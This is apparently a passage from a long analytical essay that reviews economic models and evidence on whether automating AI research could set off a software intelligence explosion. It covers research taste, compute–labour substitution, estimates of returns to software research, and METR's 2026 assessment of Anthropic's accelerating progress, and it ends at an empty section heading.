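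Having more ideas to choose from can't make up for weaker judgment. Even with a million ideas, the ordinary researcher's pick would on average be only about 1.5 standard deviations better than the typical idea. But perfect foresight is only 3.3 times as good as ordinary judgment here. If half the variation in payoffs is due to luck that nobody could foresee, the best possible judge is only 2.4 times as good as the ordinary researcher, far below the factor of 50 in the AI Futures Model.

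The gap would be wider if a few ideas were worth far more than all the others. A superhuman researcher might also think of ideas not on the list, which is probably the best reason to expect returns to continue well past the human level. The argument from luck therefore implies a ceiling on the gains from choosing well among a given set of ideas, but not on the gains from coming up with better ones.

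Another reader of the AI Futures post objected to treating taste as a general ability that rises with effective compute. This reader argued that taste is a set of rules of thumb that people learn from experiments, and that these rules become less useful as research moves into unfamiliar territory. Reading every textbook would give an AI a good start, but it would need new experiments to keep its taste up to date. If so, a shortage of chips would limit taste as well as throughput, and the model would be wrong to let taste grow while experiments stay fixed. AI does have one advantage, since one copy could pass what it learns from an experiment to all the others, whereas each human researcher sees only a small part of a company's work.

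Anthropic gives a reason to think that taste matters less than either side supposes. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. On this view, AI could speed up research a great deal without ever having good taste. Superhuman taste would also add less, because most progress would come from ordinary persistence. The exception would be an AI that could find the next Transformer in months instead of years, and we can learn very little about how likely that is from the record of ordinary progress.

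AI companies could test part of this now. A company could have its researchers and its AI systems rank the same few hundred proposals, then run all of them, including the ones everybody disliked. The results would show how uneven the payoffs are and how well anyone can predict them, and the AI could score higher than every researcher if its judgment were better. Repeating some of the experiments would give a lower bound on the role of luck. However, a company could afford this only for small experiments, and the decisions that matter most in the model may be about which large experiments to run.

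## Whether better thinking can replace experiments: one dataset with two answers

A company with perfect judgment about research proposals would still have to test some of them. Nobody can reliably predict by reasoning alone whether a change to a training method will help, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models it released.

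The need for experiments could stop a software intelligence explosion. If thinking can't replace experiments, most of the extra AI researchers that better software makes possible will be waiting for chips to run experiments on. Progress then slows, because each new gain takes more experiments than the last. Optimists answer that better researchers would design better experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and learn more from small ones.

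### A formula for substitution

Benjamin Jones's average over research tasks is an example of a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, which economists often use to describe this kind of trade-off. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the research labour, human or AI. Research effort F is then

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, represents the importance of computing power. The elasticity of substitution is σ. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company looking for the cheapest mix will raise its computing power per researcher by σ per cent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which Davidson and Houlden assumed when they gave labour a weight α.

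The table shows how research effort changes when computing power stays fixed and labour rises a thousandfold. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 | No limit |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the computing-power term, which sets a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ). At a σ of 0.71, a thousandfold increase in labour is enough to get most of the way to that ceiling.

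In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replace labour alone in the growth equation with this formula. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the familiar λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1 − γ)λ > β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of humans could then have produced an explosion without AI.

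These conditions describe the very long run. At a σ of 0.99, the ceiling in the table would be 2^99, which is far too high to matter. For the speed of takeoff, how far σ is below 1 therefore matters as much as whether it is below 1.

### The same purchases, measured in two ways

Whitfill, at MIT, and Wu, at Yale, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of computing power from chip rental rates. Over the period, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of the two, and measured how much its computing power per employee changed with the relative price.

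The first version of their model, which counts raw computing power, gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so computing power and labour look like strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Each one needs more chips as the largest models grow, so their number is proportional to research computing power divided by training computing power. The estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero the inputs are perfect complements, so extra thinking adds nothing without extra large experiments.

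An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages and staff numbers stay the same while computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and a company responds by buying a hundred times as much of it for research. In the first version, σ is 2, because a hundred is the square of ten. Now suppose the company's largest training runs also became a hundred times bigger. An experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before, but the company still runs the same number of them, so in the second version σ is 0.

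The disagreement is about what researchers learn from an experiment of a given size, so the purchases can't show which version is right. Raw computing power is the right measure if small experiments teach researchers enough, but the second version is closer if only large ones do.

The data are also weak where the two versions differ. Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much computing power was used for experiments. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, so they assumed a ratio of one third for every company in every year. A constant error in that ratio would be harmless, because it would change only the constant term in the regression. But a constant ratio also means that the number of large experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.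 The second version explains 98 per cent of the variation in the data, but this is weak evidence for it because training computing power appears on both sides of the equation.

The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently, it falls to 0.89, which is below the dividing line of 1 but within about one standard error of it. In online comments, Whitfill also accepted that better software makes experiments cheaper, so the effective price of computing power fell faster than they had assumed. This correction should lower the first estimate but leaves the second unchanged.

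One statistical argument favours the second version. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate completely. This isn't decisive, because the extra variable could make the estimate worse if both versions are wrong. Both versions also assume that companies were free to choose the cheapest mix, but a company growing as fast as OpenAI may have been limited by how quickly it could train new staff. A 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describes the findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model but leaves the experimental bottleneck to future research.

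### Evidence from outside the dataset

Before this study, sceptics had taken a σ of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. With equal weights, that limits AI progress to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers there are. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson argues against applying this figure to AI. Such estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while a takeoff would raise labour by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, so that the bottleneck would matter little at first and a great deal later.

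He also argues against the second version on historical grounds. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a moderate σ, because the research workforce grew over the same period. A commenter on Davidson's article added that individual companies may have kept running a steady number of large experiments even if the worldwide number fell.

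It is also unclear how well small experiments can substitute for large ones. Readers of *Slow corporations*, a post discussed below, pointed out that many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. One asked whether anybody could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. The post's main author, Ryan Greenblatt, replied that an AI workforce could deliberately aim for a smaller final model. He estimated that making it a thousand times smaller would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worth it if research at that scale went much faster.

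### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) approaches the question with a thought experiment about three imaginary companies. All three have the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
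| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | A normal mix | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he infers that automation would make progress at least ten times as fast, and his best guess is twenty. Someone who thinks a company would be crippled by slower and weaker staff but barely helped by faster and better staff has to explain why.

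If inputs are complementary, a sceptic can consistently agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and expect only a fourfold speed-up from AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time and, after an allowance for duplicated effort, about a third of its effective staff, so it has roughly 150 times less labour. AutomatedCorp has roughly 150 times more, leaving quality aside. In the formula with equal weights and a σ of 1, SlowCorp achieves a twelfth as much as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp achieves twelve times as much. With a σ of 0.71, SlowCorp achieves only a thirty-sixth as much, but AutomatedCorp achieves just four times as much.

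Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection with an example from farming. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power used in it has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either computing power or labour useless. They also imagine aliens who have our chips but think 50 times more slowly and have no researchers better than our median. The aliens could argue that faster staff would add little, but we can see that they would be wrong. Unless we have some reason to think that labour stops helping at exactly the human level, we should suspect that we are making the same mistake.

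There may be such a reason. Davidson, replying to an earlier version of the argument, noted that the aliens would already have more chips than they could write experiments for, so they wouldn't ask for more. Human researchers do ask for more, which suggests that computing power is already scarce for them. He still thinks the alien example is probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier view, since even very slow researchers could use spare chips to search through designs automatically.

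Another reader objected that SlowCorp would fail for the wrong reason, because nobody has developed methods for working with 625,000 chips per employee. A company that had always had so many chips and so few people would have automated more of its experiments and designed its training to finish in a day, but the reader could not guess how fast it would be. AutomatedCorp would have to make a similar adjustment, although it would have 50 years of thinking time to do so. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that coordinating many AI researchers is itself a technology, which might not improve as quickly as the number of researchers grows.

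The thought experiment is useful as a test of consistency, but it can't supply a value for σ, because the figure of ten is Greenblatt's guess about a company that has never existed. Anyone who expects little from abundant AI labour has to accept that today's companies are already short of computing power relative to talent, which companies could check. The thought experiment also accounts for researchers' speed and quality, whereas Whitfill and Wu's model treats all researchers as identical.

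### What a laboratory could test

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report computing power as a share of research spending, which they could easily do from existing records. Several years of these figures would replace the assumed ratio of one third, but the companies' spending would still be open to both interpretations.

To choose between the two versions, a company could test how well small experiments predict large ones. It could take several dozen proposed improvements, measure each at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the size of its largest training run, and then try a random sample at full size. If the improvements that did best in the small runs also did best at full size, the case for strong complements would be much weaker. Anson Ho and Whitfill call for tests like this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but note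 that only the few organisations able to afford a frontier training run could do the full-size tests.

The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose would estimate σ directly, but the changes in labour and computing power would have to be large. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises research effort by 47 per cent if σ is 2.58 and by 33 per cent if it is 0.5, a difference that would be hard to detect amid the ordinary variation between teams. With ten times the labour, effort rises 4.6-fold in the first case and 1.8-fold in the second. Asking managers instead would be cheaper, but their guesses are unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish between such values of σ.

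Hiring ten times as many people for an experiment is impractical, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. Some of the tools exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment in which an experimenter can change an AI researcher's budget while keeping everything else the same. In *TasteVal* (2026), an AI or a human expert chooses the experiments and has 40 hours on a single chip, while a separate AI writes the code. Giving successive AI models the same budget would show how much more a better researcher gets out of the same chips. But these projects are small, and a σ measured on one chip may not hold for a company with a million chips.

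A laboratory could build a modest version of SlowCorp by giving some teams a tenth of the usual time and ten times the chips. If cutting labour hurt much more than adding labour helped, that would be direct evidence that labour and compute are complements. But the trial could only test people and existing AI systems. A researcher with better judgment than any human might need far fewer experiments to reach the same result, which would change the relationship between the inputs.

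## Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration: three estimates from 2025 and 2026

A shortage of computing power for experiments would lower r, but whether that would prevent an explosion depends on how high r is to begin with. Three calculations from 2025 and 2026 estimate whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Each starts from a version of the growth equation and compares past rates of progress with a threshold.

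### Estimating r from the history of software

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) collected evidence on how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown. Their simplest estimate covers algorithms of all kinds. On large problems, the typical algorithm became about 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. The estimate is very rough, since most programmers never try to improve an algorithm.

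For fields closer to AI, Eth and Davidson used estimates from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Main difficulty in applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | The programs don't normally use neural networks |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | It counts savings in data, not in computing power |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | It uses the number of published authors as research effort |
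| Linear programming | 1.1 | The programs don't normally use neural networks |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs studied didn't use neural networks |

Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to image recognition, where the plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

Eth and Davidson then made three adjustments. The image recognition figure covers only the efficiency of training, but developers also improve models after training, for example by giving them tools, and this might double r. New models can also do things that older models couldn't do at any price, which might double it again. These two adjustments gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But computing power grew throughout the period the data covers, and it would be fixed in a software explosion, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. They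 put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if hardware stays fixed once AI can do all the research.

Each adjustment is a judgment about a factor of roughly two, which is more than the measured difference between image recognition and chess. The adjustment for fixed hardware is probably the most important. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that because software and computing power improved together, gains that depended on extra chips may be counted as software progress, making r look too high. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in computing power may have let researchers look for algorithms at a new scale, where the easy ideas were still available. With fixed hardware, they would run out of new scales.

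There is evidence that many past improvements depended on scale, helping large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the available computing power limits how much better algorithms can help, so AI on fixed hardware would eventually stop improving. But they point out that companies may have looked for algorithms suited to large computers because they were buying large computers. If companies couldn't buy more, they might look for other kinds of algorithms and find them. University groups work with much smaller budgets, so their record could provide a partial test of this.

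### How far software is from its limits

Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best, and r falls to zero as software approaches it. The size of an explosion therefore depends on how far away that limit is.

Eth and Davidson compare AI with the brain to argue that AI software could still improve a lot. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 by the time a person is 30. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26, so training could become about a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning. Estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain, and the comparison doesn't show how much further software could improve.

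The range from a million to ten million billion comes from Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* To estimate the gains beyond the brain's efficiency, Davidson asked various people which improvements were possible and how large they might be, then had others review the results. One part of the estimate, a factor of 3 to 30 that Davidson calls "especially ungrounded", covers every improvement left off the list. He also accepts that a much wider range would be fair, which would make very large explosions more likely.

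A simple calculation shows how much this guess matters. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero at the limit. Let λ be 0.6 and the first doubling take eleven days, which is the recent three months divided by eight to account for an eightfold jump.

| | Limit a million times away | Limit ten million billion times away |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in efficiency before r falls to 1 | 10-fold | 460-fold |
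| Time for the first five doublings | 54 days | 51 days |
| Doublings in the first year | 14 | 25 |
| Gain in the first year | 16,000-fold | 30 million-fold |

At the recent pace, 14 doublings would take three and a half years and 25 would take more than six. But the two cases are almost identical for nearly two months, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by the speed of progress.

### More tasks or cheaper labour

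Eth and Davidson start at the point where AI can do all AI research. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* starts earlier, when AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. Tadepalli objects that in the usual growth equation, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

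AI has to take over more research tasks as well as become cheaper. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, AI can do half of the research tasks. People still have to do the other half, however cheap AI becomes. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one task can make up for another, the company could never achieve more than about six times what its researchers would achieve alone. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370 times.

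Now suppose AI can do nearly every task, but the company's chips can run the equivalent of only 1,000 researchers. Its total research effort can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers. Letting AI do more tasks would only divide the same chips among more tasks, so the total can't grow unless each chip does more work.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each part. The efficiency return is r, applied to running AI instead of training it. The capability return is calculated the same way, but counts doublings of the maximum set by the human tasks. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1, and in the long run the lower one determines how fast progress accelerates.

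The efficiency calculation is the simpler of the two. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and that staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07.

The capability calculation uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The full calculation is

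capability returns = (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × g)

Here h is the growth rate of the time horizon (1.93), s is software's share of it (0.46), and g is the growth rate of research staff (0.86). The number k (1.31) describes how quickly long tasks become rarer, and σ (0.61) describes how well one research task can substitute for another.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

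| | Central estimate | 95 per cent range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

An explosion therefore happened in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs were chosen to cover the published evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise probability. A firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations.

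Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

The central estimate of efficiency progress combines four studies with widely differing results. Half the weight goes to a study of how quickly open models became cheaper to run at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After allowing for better hardware, it found a 3.2-fold gain each year. The other three get a sixth each. One found a gain of about 2.5-fold a year in training image recognition models, and another found about 2.7-fold a year in training language models. The last counted only improvements that help at every scale, and found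 a gain of about 9 per cent a year.

The first study alone would put efficiency returns at about 1.4, and the last alone would put them at about 0.1. Weighting all four studies equally would lower the central estimate from 1.07 to 0.92. Either set of weights is reasonable, so the central estimate is no real evidence about whether the true value is above or below 1.

Capability returns are further from the threshold, but they are estimated from little data. Tadepalli estimated k from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including tasks of more than one hour lowers k to 0.52 and capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above 1. A bigger problem is that research projects can last months, and METR's tasks have clearer goals and are easier to score than most research. The estimate therefore depends on AI taking over long, vague projects at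 the rate implied by short, well-defined ones.

If efficiency is the obstacle, governments could prevent an explosion by slowing efficiency progress alone. Tadepalli calculates that lowering efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would be enough at the central estimate. But the range runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a government couldn't know whether a 6 per cent cut was far too small or unnecessary. The model also treats superhuman research taste as just another gain in efficiency, so it can't represent the kind of explosion that the AI Futures Project expects.

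### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues ask a question about the present, which is how much each improvement in AI has to help research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on many tests on a single scale. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort
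- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index
- the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7

They use 1 for the return to research, because efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last quantity, based on how much models have gained from more computing power. The threshold for the middle quantity is then 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

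The same result follows without the formula. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index. If the return to research is 1, the next tenfold gain needs ten times the research effort. AI can supply all of that extra effort only if each of the 15 points raises research effort by roughly 15 per cent, compounded.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

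Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

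Even 9 per cent may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineers' work is only part of what research needs. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is 4.4 per cent. AI would have had to make research about ten times as productive to reach the threshold over those 16 points.

But 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the latest eight points, each of those points added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic progress was tenfold a year, the higher estimate, and research effort still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent average. Faster growth in research effort would raise it again.

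In a METR note, two team members call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure about the effect of better models on algorithmic progress.

### Acceleration that stays within AI research

The feedback loop needs AI that can improve algorithms, but not AI that can run a hospital or negotiate a contract. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps with AI research, from broad capability, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate while broad capability does not, for example if AI needed scarce data to learn other kinds of work. They expect an acceleration to appear first in fields where a computer can check results, including software and mathematics. Anyone looking for an explosion in economic growth could therefore miss it.

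The narrow loop might also be short-lived. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two training steps that use equal amounts of computing power, training can become at most twice as efficient. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can likewise improve by at most a factor of two. Unless AI learned to improve something else, progress in both cases would speed up and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

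METR found something similar when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and their returns fell off much more slowly. An agent that quickly stops finding improvements can make research faster for a while without sustaining an acceleration.

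### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could share for each part of their condition. To estimate algorithmic progress, outsiders need to know how much computing power companies have used to train models since 2024. To estimate research effort, they need to know total research spending over time and how companies divide it among staff, data, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Staff numbers would be more useful if companies separated researchers from engineers and reported seniority.

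The effect of capability on research is harder to get from company records. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability helps, figures for the share of technical advances that AI produced, and tests of AI working alone on real training problems. A 9 per cent gain in research productivity per point of capability would be hard to distinguish from a 15 per cent gain in a trial with models only one point apart. With models five points apart, research would become about 1.5 times as productive at the lower rate and twice as productive at the higher one, a difference that would be much easier to detect.

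### How the three estimates compare

| | What it estimates | Result | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Whether progress accelerates once AI does all the research | r of 0.5 to 2, and a 30–60% chance of an explosion | The allowance for fixed hardware |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Whether AI is gaining tasks and becoming cheaper fast enough | Both conditions met in 49% of simulations | The rate of efficiency progress |
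| Cunningham and colleagues | Whether the present feedback loop is strong enough | 9% a point, against a threshold of 15% | The effect of one point on research |

Cunningham and colleagues could be right about 2026 and Eth and Davidson right about a later year, because a feedback loop can be too weak to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the research and become strong enough when AI does nearly all of it. The three estimates aren't independent. They all use the same Epoch AI study of language models from 2012 to 2023, so an error in that study would affect all of them.

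*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold in a different way. Burtsev models AI progress as a loop and compares how much each gain helps to produce the next with how much harder research becomes. A company can also move fast by spending more, so fast progress isn't evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold. A loop that has just crossed it may look like ordinary progress for some time. Suppose each gain leads to one 1.2 times as large in the next generation of models, and a generation takes six months. The gains then take almost two years to double in size, however many researchers the company has. Burtsev also shows that if companies learn from one another, the industry as a whole can be above the threshold even when every company is below it.

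The delay could shrink as training becomes more efficient. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But a company that uses efficiency gains to shorten runs has less of those gains left for making better models.

Better data would probably narrow the estimates of efficiency progress, research spending and the effect of AI on productivity within a year or two, but would help much less in testing the assumption that these relationships stay the same far outside the observed range. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that economists have tested such growth models against growth of a few per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues ask only about the present, so they don't rely on constant elasticities, but their threshold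 therefore can't show how long an acceleration would last.

The distance to the limit of software is even harder to measure. In the example with two limits, r falls to 0.9 after five doublings if the limit is close and to 1.09 if it is far. Nobody can currently estimate r precisely enough to distinguish those values. Even a perfect estimate would be enough to infer the distance only if r falls steadily, but r might stay level until software is close to the limit.

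## What an inside measurement settled: METR's study of Anthropic in 2026

AI companies keep private most of the numbers needed for growth models, including their research spending, their use of chips and the abilities of their unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic let METR see many of these numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that it also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR did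 not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outside estimates of r lack. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

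Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### How much faster

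METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable results, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
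| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index without the latest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year, while at 1.1 times little would have changed. The 95 per cent interval covers only the statistical noise in one analysis, so the wider range is a better guide to the uncertainty. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

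The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the slow-corporation thought experiment, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, calls it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Data from inside a company can evidently change the views of people who follow the subject closely, although these people were already worried.

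### What caused the speed-up

A model trained with more computing power usually scores higher, even without new ideas. If Anthropic had begun enlarging its training runs faster than before, the index would also have risen faster. METR had the company's data on training computing power and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the acceleration.

METR guesses AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the later acceleration to AI.

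Ruling out training computing power does not rule out the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing their ideas. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

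If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the acceleration and chips for 45 per cent. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by labour's share attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI. This assumes that Anthropic could get extra chips without paying much higher prices or taking them from customers and training runs. If it couldn't, research computing power would have grown less and AI's share would be larger.

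Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. Anthropic may have bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, in which case AI caused the whole effect. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen with hardware fixed, so Tadepalli's smaller share is the relevant one for that question. If overall progress doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast using METR's 80 per cent, and about 1.4 times as fast using Tadepalli's 44 per cent.

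The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a year after OpenAI did. On the public index, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's pace doubled in much the same way, but not until late 2025.

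Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR's account is compatible with a late start of this kind, since it allows for other causes in 2025 and gives AI's main role as keeping the pace up since then. The public data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Reasoning training alone would not easily explain a second doubling at OpenAI, which has had reasoning models for two years and now also has capable agents.

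### From doubled progress to labour ten times as fast

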